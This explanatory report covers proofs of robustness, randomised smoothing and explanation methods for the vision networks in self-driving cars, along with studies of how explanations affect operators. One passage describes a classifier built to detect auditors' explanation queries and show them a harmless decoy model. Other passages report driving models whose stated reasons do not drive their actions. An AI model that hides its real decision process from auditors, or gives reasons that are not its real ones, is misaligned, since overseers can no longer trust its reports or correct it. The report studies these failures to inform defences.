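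Image networks are much harder to check. The competition's largest has 138 million parameters (numbers set during training), and the organisers gave the tools six hours for 18 checks on it. Some of these checks allowed changes to all 150,528 colour values in an image, while others allowed changes to only one pixel. The researchers who proposed benchmarks with newer designs had to shrink the networks first. The two vision transformers, which use the type of architecture behind most recent AI models, have at most 76,000 parameters, whereas a robot's vision-language model can have billions.

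The competition also includes three traffic-sign networks, with between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters. Most of their weights are either +1 or −1, which simplifies the arithmetic, and their images measure at most 64 by 64 pixels. The benchmark has 45 checks, covering three photographs per network and five limits on the change, from 1 to 15 brightness steps. Each check may take up to eight minutes. Even if a tool proved all 45, the proofs would cover only nine photographs. The most accurate of the three networks classifies 96.45% of German test signs correctly but only 81.50% of Chinese ones, and proofs about German photographs would not measure this drop in accuracy.

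One benchmark comes closer to testing physical changes. It checks whether an indoor robot's classifier gives the same answer after the camera makes a tiny movement, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees.

How far a proof can be trusted also depends on the program that produced it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning tool in the main track, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,493 properties and found counterexamples to another 1,082, with no wrong answers. Three of the other six tools gave some wrong or unsupported answers. Most of those answers came from one tool, whose developer describes its positive results as high-confidence but not sound.

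Some counterexamples also worked on one computer and failed on another, because processors round numbers differently. This matters for a car, whose chip probably differs from the one the maker used for the proof. For 2026 the organisers fixed the software version and the rounding tolerance. This makes the results reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't settle what counts as valid in borderline cases.

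Vibecheck, a verifier that its developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, took second place in the 2026 competition. AI may well make verification cheaper, but people who rely on the proofs then need a reason to trust code that perhaps nobody has read closely. The competition includes problems with known answers to catch faulty tools, and a wrong answer loses as many points as fifteen correct ones earn. Kaulen and colleagues suggest that a better long-term solution is to require each tool to produce a proof that others can check. A regulator could then use a small, trusted checking program instead of having to trust the verifier.

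### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing works on networks that are too large for formal verification. Instead of classifying an image once, the system makes many copies, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the leading label wins with probability *pA* and the runner-up has probability *pB*, then no change shorter than the radius *R* can alter the overall answer:

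$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Suppose σ is 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and the network labels 99% of the noisy copies "stop" and the remaining 1% "speed limit 45". Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so *R* = 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

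An attacker who shifts the image also shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it. Most of the new cloud overlaps with the old one, which limits how fast the votes can change. In the worst case, a shift of one standard deviation lowers the leading label's vote share by one standard deviation on the bell curve and raises the runner-up's by the same amount. Here the two labels tie after a shift of 2.33 standard deviations, or 2.33 × 0.5 = 1.16.

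This guarantee holds against any attack within that distance. But the distance is an L2 distance between lists of colour values, and 1.16 is very small. Spread evenly over an image of 200 by 200 pixels, it changes each value by less than one brightness step out of 255. Turning a single pixel from black to white takes a distance of 1.73, which is more than the guarantee covers.

A sticker on the sign might cover 20 by 20 pixels, or 1% of the image, and change each colour value there by half the scale. The altered image would be about 17.3 from the original, fifteen times the guaranteed radius. To extend the guarantee to this sticker with the same share of votes, σ would have to be about 7.4. Noise that strong, more than seven times the difference between black and white, would hide the sign completely. Driving a few metres closer can also change the image by far more than 1.16, although the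 sign is the same. Pixel distance is a poor measure of how hard a change is to make on the road or how much it alters the meaning of the scene.

Smoothing has other limits. Vassilev and colleagues note that it typically gives a guarantee for only some of the test images. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* adds that the guaranteed radii are usually smaller than changes people can't see, and that smoothing takes substantial computation.

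The guarantee also shows only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) mentions the Shadow Attack, which researchers designed to break certified defences. It makes smooth, natural-looking changes that exceed the certified radius, and the system then gives a wrong label with a guarantee that looks valid. The theorem still holds because it covers only the neighbourhood of the image the system received.

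### What robustness costs in accuracy

Making a network more robust usually makes it less accurate on ordinary images. Adversarial training discourages the network from relying on the faint textures that attackers exploit, but those textures also carry some useful information. Vassilev and colleagues call the trade-off inherent.

Recent figures show how large the cost can be. For the 2026 competition, Kaulen trained image classifiers with the latest methods for making networks easier to verify. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. These are the results on CIFAR-10, as Ladner and colleagues report them:

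| Largest change per colour value | Network | Correct on unaltered images | Proved robust | Undecided when time ran out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

Networks trained for the larger limit get more than 40% of CIFAR-10 images wrong even without an attack, whereas ordinary networks get well under 10% wrong. At that limit, the best proved robust accuracy is about 35%, while the best model in CodeSOTA's list has a robust accuracy of 71.1% under AutoAttack. The gap shows how much lower the figures are when a developer has to prove robustness as well as survive known attacks. It doesn't measure how much AutoAttack misses, because the two figures come from different networks.

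At the smaller limit, the true robustness figure is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide one, because some images remain undecided. The wide network might therefore be more robust, although the standard network ranks higher when only the lower bounds are compared. A faster computer or a longer time limit could reverse that ranking without any change to the networks.

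Hardening a model against attacks can increase its errors on ordinary inputs, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose, for illustration, that hardening a sign reader raises its error rate on ordinary signs by 10 percentage points and lowers its error rate on doctored signs by 60 points. If all errors are equally harmful, hardening reduces the total harm only when more than one sign in seven is doctored. In real systems, hardening may add far fewer errors for each one it prevents, and an attacker can choose the junction where an error does the most harm. Still, a manufacturer that optimized only for a robustness score could easily make a car more dangerous.

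### Why failure-free hours don't count against an attacker

Safety engineers can test for random failures more simply, by running the system for a long time and counting the failures. If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. So after *n* trials without a failure, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*.

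Showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would take about three billion hours of operation without a failure. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles driving day and night would need about 34 years to reach that total. The test conditions also have to resemble future use, and if the maker retrains the network, the testing arguably has to start again.

ISO/IEC 24029, the international series of standards on the robustness of neural networks, covers both testing and formal proof. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, classifies the methods as statistical, formal or empirical. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods. Neither part sets a pass mark for products.

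The 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound on the system's average failure rate when inputs arrive the way they did in the test. A network that misreads only one printed pattern, which nobody has ever displayed, would pass the three billion hours of testing and then fail the first time an attacker displayed it.

Counting failed attacks instead of hours doesn't help, because attacks aren't independent draws from a fixed population. After 300 failed attacks, 3/*n* would put the next one's chance of success below 1%, but a later attacker can read about the earlier failures and try something else. Tramèr and colleagues did more or less this when they broke thirteen defences that had survived their developers' tests.

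The rule does work in randomised smoothing, because the tester draws the noise and the attacker can't influence it. If 300 noisy copies of an image all get the same label, the tester can be 95% confident that *pA* is at least 0.99. Doing this live for a camera with 30 frames per second would take 9,000 network runs per second.

Proofs for individual images have a related weakness. If a verifier proves robustness for 66% of a large random sample of test images, a similar share of new images should also be robust. But an attacker can choose which sign to alter and at what time of day, and will look for an image on which the model is not robust.

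## What do explanation methods reveal about a model, and how reliable are they?

Engineers use explanation methods to learn what a model relied on, such as whether a camera recognized a stop sign by its octagonal shape or by its pole. An attack can show that the camera fails on an altered image, and a proof can show that no small change will make it fail, but neither shows which features it used. Explanations vary a great deal in fidelity, which is how closely they match what the model computed.

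Fidelity is easy to confuse with plausibility. Any driver would accept a heat map that highlights the octagon of a stop sign. But if the network relied on the pole, the map is wrong, and an engineer who trusts it will stop looking for the fault.

### Heat maps of influential pixels

A heat map colours each pixel by its influence on a chosen score, such as the score for "stop sign". The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. When a network is very confident, small changes hardly affect the score, so the gradient can be close to zero even on the stop sign itself.

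Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a blank image, fading in the real one and adding up the gradients along the way:

$$\phi_j = (x_j - \bar{x}_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(\bar{x} + \alpha(x-\bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha$$

Here *x* is the real image, x̄ is the blank one, *f* is the score, and φ is the influence of pixel value *j*. The influences add up to the difference between the two images' scores. They depend heavily on the choice of blank image. If it is black, as it often is, the first bracket is zero for every black pixel, so the method assigns no influence to the black digits on a speed-limit sign, however much the network depends on them.

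Two other explanation methods matter for the tests below. Grad-CAM works on a late layer of the network and produces a blurry patch over part of the image. Guided backpropagation discards negative values while calculating the gradient, which gives much sharper pictures.

Even an accurate heat map shows only where the influential pixels are. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes a dog photograph whose heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Likewise, an engineer can't tell from a map centred on a speed-limit sign why the network classified the sign as 80 instead of 30.

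### LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP need no access to the network's weights. For images, the tester makes many copies of the picture with different parts covered, runs the network on each copy and records how the score changes. LIME then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. Each part's weight in that sum estimates its influence on the score.

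SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The value of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

*N* is the set of all *n* features, and *v(S)* is the score when only the features in the group *S* are visible. The term in brackets is how much feature *i* adds to that group's score. The fraction turns the sum into an average over every possible order of uncovering the features.

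Suppose a photograph has three features: the octagon, the lettering and the pole. The octagon and the lettering each add 30 points to the "stop" score. The pole adds 30 points only if the octagon is visible. With all three visible, the score is 90.

Three features can be uncovered in six orders. The lettering always adds 30, so its value is 30. The pole adds 30 only when it comes after the octagon, which happens in three of the six orders, so its value is 15. The octagon adds 30 when it comes before the pole and 60 when it comes after, because uncovering it then also adds the pole's 30. Its value is therefore 45, and the three values add up to 90.

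Without the pole, the score would fall by 30, from 90 to 60. An engineer might conclude that it would fall by only 15, because SHAP splits the joint effect of the octagon and the pole evenly between them. That is a reasonable way to divide credit, but it doesn't reliably predict what happens when the pole is missing.

Three features have only eight combinations, but 20 patches of an image have more than a million, so the software samples some of them. The tester also has to choose what replaces a covered patch. A stop sign with a grey rectangle over it is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's response to it may poorly predict how the network behaves on the road.

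### Counterfactuals and proofs

A counterfactual is a changed input that would have produced a different output. If a car reads a 30 sign as 80, a useful counterfactual might be the same sign with a wider gap on the left of the 3. Anyone can check it by running the network on the changed image. But the smallest change that alters the label is often an adversarial example, which doesn't help an engineer, so the search for counterfactuals has to be limited to changes that could plausibly occur.

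Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, combined counterfactuals with formal verification. Their program goes through an image pixel by pixel, using a verifier to check whether each pixel, together with all those already set aside as irrelevant, can vary within a limit without changing the label. If so, the program sets that pixel aside too. If not, the pixel becomes part of the explanation, and the verifier's counterexample serves as a counterfactual. When the program finishes, it has proved that no permitted change to the irrelevant pixels can change the label.

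On German road signs, the explanations concentrated on the symbols and largely ignored the surroundings, which is reassuring about that network. The guarantee behind these explanations is also much stronger than what faster methods offer. The team compared them with Anchors, which picks out image segments that should be enough to determine the network's answer. After 1,000 changes to the rest of the picture, only 15 of 100 Anchors explanations for road signs still held.

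The proofs are slow and narrow, though. Wu and colleagues needed an average of 854 seconds per sign and let each pixel vary by only 0.5% of its range, little more than one brightness step out of 255. *FAME* (2026) has since produced formal explanations for a larger type of image network, but it used the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10, and these methods are still far from handling images from a car's camera.

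### Concepts and internal features

Engineers think more in terms of octagons and poles than pixels, and concept-based methods let them test a network in those terms. To test for octagons, an engineer collects pictures with and without them, records the network's internal activity on both sets, and finds the direction in that activity that separates the two sets. If a small shift in that direction raises the "stop" score, the network is sensitive to octagons. The engineer can repeat the test with poles, but must first suspect that poles affect the score.

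Researchers can use sparse autoencoders without first guessing what a network detects. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train the autoencoder, a second, simpler network, to rewrite the first network's activity as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Ideally, one feature would respond to octagons and another to poles.

Researchers developed this approach mainly on language models, where recent results are sobering. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four designs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three designs reproduced the data fairly well but recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth recovered 43%.

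The team also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping key parts of the autoencoders fixed at random values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did just as well at editing the model's behaviour. So a high score is weak evidence that the features are real. The scores themselves are part of the problem. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that only some measures distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones on photographs, so researchers can at least use those measures.

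### How researchers test fidelity

The usual test of an explanation is deletion, in which the tester covers the pixels that the explanation ranks highest and checks whether the model's score falls faster than it does when other pixels are covered. As with the grey rectangle, the score may fall just because the picture looks strange. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore proposes that a faithful explanation must predict the effect of changes to the input within a stated tolerance, and that those changes must be of a kind that appeared in the model's training data.

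There are many tests of whether an explanation is faithful, and they don't always agree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that two accepted criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. If a rule required only "faithful explanations", a manufacturer could choose a test that its product passes.

International standards don't yet settle how reliable an explanation must be. In September 2025 ISO published ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability. According to the scope statement from the British standards body BSI, it describes methods for meeting different groups' explainability objectives and gives guidance on which methods suit which objectives. That helps a manufacturer choose a method, but the scope includes no minimum fidelity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) goes further with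 a reporting checklist that includes at least one fidelity measure, one stability measure and one randomisation check.

### Maps that survive the destruction of the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced randomisation checks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If a heat map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after.

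Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the networks lost their learned weights, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation stayed the same even after all the learned weights were gone. Integrated gradients fell in between. The outline of a bird in one photograph remained visible after many layers had lost their learned weights, although the pattern of positive and negative influence had broken down almost immediately.

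In a second test, the team trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the picture. The maps that failed closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without a trained model. Such a filter would also trace the octagon, regardless of what the sign camera had learned.

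*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of this check depends on the images used. If a picture has one obvious object, almost any map will outline it. When the researchers used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed. The criticism is fair, and it means that failing the check on one set of images doesn't make a method unreliable everywhere. Passing doesn't prove that a map is faithful to the model either, since a map can change with the weights and still be wrong. Some newer designs pass, including the image network in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

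### What feature attribution cannot establish

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general limit on methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the influences it assigns add up to the difference between the actual score and a baseline score. It is linear if a feature that doesn't interact with the others gets the influence it would have on its own.

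For example, suppose the "stop" score depends only on the sign's brightness. Completeness then requires the influence of brightness to equal the score for this image minus the average score for the baseline images. Two networks could both give a score of 90 at every brightness close to this image's, while the first averages 90 on the baseline images and the second averages 20. The influence of brightness is then 0 for the first network and 70 for the second, although they behave identically near this image. Changing a network's scores only at brightnesses far from this image's can produce any value for the influence.

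The theorem concerns someone who uses only the attribution to decide between two hypotheses, such as "the score depends on this feature near this image" and "it doesn't". Let the specificity be the chance of correctly keeping the first hypothesis and the sensitivity the chance of correctly rejecting it, each in the worst case. For flexible models such as neural networks,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

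In the worst case, a coin flip does equally well. Real networks might be better behaved, so the researchers also ran experiments on eight datasets, training ten networks on each. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods such as plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

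The image experiments treated single pixels as features, but single pixels are of little interest. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related impossibility result for individual features but a positive one for groups of them, which suggests attributing influence to whole objects. More recent evidence on SHAP is not much more favorable. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to features from a sparse autoencoder, then changed those features directly to measure their effects. SHAP's values correlated only weakly with the size of the effects (0.28 at most) and did not correlate significantly with their direction.

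Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times. In their example, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect, with over 90% probability and no false alarms, whether a sufficiently smooth model is sensitive to a ten-pixel watermark. For the sign camera, an engineer could edit the poles out of a few thousand photographs and count how many of the model's answers change. This test is a more reliable way than any heat map to find out whether the poles affect those answers.

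A direct test works only for a cue that somebody has thought of. Heat maps would be most valuable for finding cues that nobody has thought of, but *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) found that three classes of explanation method revealed misleading cues only some of the time, even when the researchers were looking for a particular one. A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some methods can detect unknown cues. It is therefore reasonable to use explanations to identify possible misleading cues if a direct test follows, but a heat map that shows nothing suspicious is not evidence that the model uses no such cues.

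### Explanations that a manufacturer can rig

So far the errors have been honest ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, asked what a dishonest developer could do if a regulator could query a model but not inspect it. They used the fact that LIME and SHAP query the model with artificial inputs, which are easy to recognise. Their classifier has two parts:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

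The biased model *f* makes the real decisions, and the harmless model ψ handles the artificial queries. Volkswagen's diesel cars worked on the same principle, with software that detected an emissions test and reduced emissions only during the test.

The team tried this on records of criminal defendants, crime rates in American communities and German loan applicants. The biased models decided purely by race or, for the loans, by gender. When the disguised models used one harmless decoy feature, LIME ranked it first for every test case in the two crime datasets and for 91% of the loan applicants. SHAP was harder to fool, but the trick still removed race or gender from first place in 84% to 100% of cases. However, the classifier disguised from SHAP agreed with the original on only 75% to 91% of test cases.

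The study used small tables of data and did not test the technique on camera images, but a half-covered stop sign should be at least as easy to recognise as an artificial loan application. Work on countermeasures continues, for example in *SHLIME* (2025). A regulator who can inspect the whole system, including any code that sorts the inputs, is in a much better position than one who can only send queries.

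Outsiders can manipulate explanations too. Slack and colleagues cite research in which invisible changes to an image gave its heat map an arbitrary appearance. An attacker who can alter a camera's images might therefore also mislead an investigator who later asks for an explanation.

### Driving models that give reasons

Some recent driving models produce sentences along with a planned path, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk." The sentence may have nothing to do with the path, even if it reads like an ideal explanation. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that some designs derive both from the same visual features without making the path depend on the text, partly because long written reasoning is too slow for driving.

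In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested the connection between reasoning and action in four models. They kept the camera images fixed, changed the meaning of the model's reasons (for example, from "nudge left" to "nudge right") and measured how far the planned path moved. They then subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning and compared the remainder with the effect of blanking the cameras.

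In Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5, changing the text's meaning moved the path 14% to 19% as far as blanking the cameras did, so the text had some influence, but far less than the images. In two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, changing the meaning had an average effect of about 3%, compared with about 16% for deleting the text or replacing it with filler. These two models depended on having some text in that position, but its meaning had little effect.

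The researchers also compared the stated direction with the side where the unedited path ended. Alpamayo-1.5 matched its own statement in 71 of 155 scenes, slightly worse than a coin flip. This measure may be too harsh, because a car that nudges left around a truck and then follows a bend can end up on the right. AutoVLA matched in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset, even though rewriting its reasons barely affected its driving. Its text often describes the manoeuvre correctly without causing it, so engineers can't use it to find out why the car turned.

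When the team erased an object that a model had cited, such as a parked truck, the model's new explanation no longer mentioned it. The explanation therefore depends on the scene, but the new path didn't always follow the manoeuvre it described.

Other studies broadly agree. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reports that, in a simulator benchmark, Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning shaped its actions but ORION's did not. This matches Manalu and colleagues' ranking, and the disagreement is mostly about how strong an influence has to be to count. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) reports that small image changes altered how the earlier Alpamayo-R1 drove, sometimes enough to cause a collision, while its stated reasons stayed the same.

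*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on which objects in a scene affected the car and what would happen if those objects changed. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered more accurately did not tend to produce better driving paths, although a comparison of so few models could have detected only a strong correlation.

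Developers are trying to tie a model's stated reasons more closely to its actions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) adds a reward for faithful reasons during training. For robot arms, *Drive the Thoughts* describes a system that generates several possible movements, simulates them and picks one whose outcome matches the robot's written plan. This check can catch a robot that is about to depart from its plan, but it can't show that the robot's stated reason was the real one.

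### Should high-stakes models be readable instead?

Rudin thinks that trying to explain opaque models is a mistake. An explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases, perhaps a tenth of them, and nobody knows which. Rudin wants policymakers to refuse opaque models for high-stakes decisions unless developers have seriously tried to build an interpretable one, whose workings people can follow directly.

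Rudin calls the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy a myth. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data, which improved accuracy more than the choice of algorithm did. The theoretical argument is that limited data usually fit many different models about equally well, and a large enough set of good models probably includes a simple one.

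The grid data consisted of meaningful quantities, such as cable and inspection records, whereas a camera supplies pixels. An engineer could write a readable program that reports a stop sign when it finds eight corners and enough red, but the program would still need a way to find corners in the rain. Engineers turned to neural networks because rules for that kept failing. Rudin accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images and proposes prototype networks. Such a network compares parts of a new image with stored parts of training images, and the similarity scores determine its answer. On the sign camera, it might report "stop" because one patch resembles the corner of a known stop sign and another resembles its lettering.

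The evidence for images now favours Rudin on accuracy. *OPAL* (2026) compared interpretable prototype networks with their ordinary counterparts on datasets of similar-looking categories. The interpretable networks were at least as accurate in 39 of 45 comparisons, and their accuracy was 2.94 percentage points higher on average overall. The result doesn't hold for every kind of data. In *ProtoSemImage* (2026), a prototype model sorted documents into 20 topics with 17.8% accuracy, compared with 57.2% for a conventional model, and most of the loss came from the matching step.

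It is less clear how much a prototype network explains. The prototype layer sits on top of an ordinary neural network, which determines what counts as similar. The engineer learns that an image patch resembles a stored stop sign, but not whether the resemblance lies in the shape, the colour or a faint texture that an attacker could print. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) proves which similarities are enough to guarantee the network's answer, but does not explain the similarities themselves.

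These benchmarks also cover single-image classification, which is only part of driving. Rudin's rule therefore seems well founded for a component that uses a few meaningful measurements, such as a grid-failure predictor. A developer can often make a camera-based model partly interpretable with little loss of accuracy, but not so interpretable that a reviewer can read it like code.

### What explanations give away to attackers

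A detailed explanation can help an attacker as well as an engineer by showing how changes to the input affect the model's output. A gradient heat map, for example, shows which way to change each pixel to lower the "stop" score. For an image of 200 by 200 pixels, an attacker would need about 120,000 queries to estimate the gradient one colour value at a time, but only one query if the interface returns the raw gradient. A counterfactual can be even more useful to an attacker because it may already be a working adversarial example.

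Explanations can also help someone copy a model. Adebayo and colleagues note that when a model is just a weighted sum of its inputs, the gradient consists of the weights, so a single explanation reveals nearly the whole model. Many neural networks behave like a different weighted sum in each small region of possible inputs, and each raw gradient map reveals the weights for one region. With enough of these maps, an attacker could build a better substitute network and use it to prepare attacks. This matters for cars that resist published attacks partly because their networks are secret.

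Prototype networks also have a privacy problem, because their explanations are pieces of training images. Showing part of a patient's scan may be harmful, unlike showing part of a stop sign.

How much an explanation helps an attacker depends on its detail. An attacker would learn almost nothing from a dashboard message such as "Slowing down for a 30 sign". A blurred map that shows only how strongly each part of the image influenced the output hides which way to change the pixels, but it also hides the information that broke down first when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the model's weights. A manufacturer could give the full maps to its own engineers and to certifiers bound by confidentiality, and the coarse ones to everyone else.

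## Do explanations help operators, certifiers and accident investigators?

A driver may have a few seconds to decide whether to brake, a certifier has months to decide whether to approve a car, and an investigator can spend more than a year working out why one crashed. The driver needs to know that the car hasn't detected a pedestrian, the certifier needs to know that its camera system recognises stop signs by their poles, and the investigator needs to know what the software did in the last seconds before impact. Most experiments on explanations have involved operators, and the results are mixed.

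### Operators

An operator deciding whether to act on a system's output can err by accepting a wrong output, which is called over-reliance, or by rejecting a correct one. An explanation should help the operator tell wrong outputs from correct ones. An explanation that only makes the operator agree more often will still seem to help if the system is usually right.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays and judged how likely each of three diagnoses was. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when heat maps accompanied the predictions.

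The researchers also showed the clinicians models deliberately trained to be biased, including one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Even so, the clinicians' accuracy was 9.1 points lower than without AI when they saw the heat maps, and 11.3 points lower when they did not. The difference between the two was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better with heat maps. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but even a 7.2-point gain would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

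*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reported better results with heat maps. In one experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory checked pictures of circuit boards for defects, and in another, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions on X-rays. Everyone saw a score from an AI model, and half also saw a heat map. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of accuracy on normal images and accuracy on images with a defect or lesion.

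| | Score only | Score and heat map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factory workers: balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Factory workers: followed correct outputs | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Factory workers: overruled wrong outputs | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists: balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Radiologists: followed correct outputs | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Radiologists: overruled wrong outputs | 57.7% | 50.8% |

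The factory workers got better at both accepting correct outputs and overruling wrong ones, but the radiologists mostly accepted more of everything, by 9.7 percentage points for correct outputs and 6.9 for wrong ones. This helps when the model is usually right but hurts under attack, because a successful attacker picks inputs on which the model is wrong. The overruling rates are uncertain, because the models' published accuracy implies that each was wrong on only about five images, and the rates depend heavily on which images those were.

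One likely reason for the difference is that the factory workers could check the explanation more easily. The heat map marked where a board differed from a faultless one, so a worker could look there for a missing component. A faint shadow on an X-ray is harder to judge, even when a heat map marks it.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the idea that people check an AI's answer only when checking is worth the effort. In five experiments, 731 people tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference to over-reliance in easy mazes but reduced it in harder ones, especially when the explanations were easier to follow. People also relied less on wrong answers when a correct one paid more. So explanations can reduce over-reliance if the task is hard and checking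 the explanation is much quicker than doing the task. A heat map of a stop sign doesn't meet these conditions, because a driver can read the sign faster than the map.

Across many experiments, the average benefit of explanations is small. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined studies with 7,706 participants that compared AI support with and without explanations. Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations, so a typical person with explanations would do better than about 54% of people without them. The effect was 0.05 and not significant in studies with a low risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with a high risk. AI with explanations improved performance by 0.52 compared with no AI, so most of the gain comes from the AI's output. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

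Whether clinicians like an explanation is a poor guide to whether it helps them. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, reports that clinicians generally rate heat maps favourably. But in one of the most rigorous experiments it covers, AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heat maps raised it only to 88.5%. When an explanation led a surgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

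Fluent written explanations may be worse. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations from language models made people follow the AI more often without making their decisions more accurate. Much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. This is a reason to be cautious about driving models that generate written explanations, especially because the reasons given may have little influence on the driving.

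### Drivers and air traffic controllers

A driver supervising a partly automated car often gets no warning when something is wrong. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put 48 drivers in a simulator where the automation failed six times without warning, for example by missing a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a parked car. A windscreen display showed boxes around the objects the car had detected, its planned path, both or neither. An attentive driver could notice that the pedestrian had no box, or that the planned path ran through them.

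The boxes raised drivers' ratings of their own awareness by about 0.6 points on a scale that went up to 7. The planned path had no significant effect on awareness, but it raised trust by 15.5 points, from an average in the thirties or forties. Showing both raised trust by 20.8 points. None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over in time, which they did in about 85% of cases. More aware drivers took over more successfully, so the boxes may help indirectly. With 12 drivers per display, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The increase in trust is worrying because drivers gave every rating just after a failure in which the car missed a hazard.

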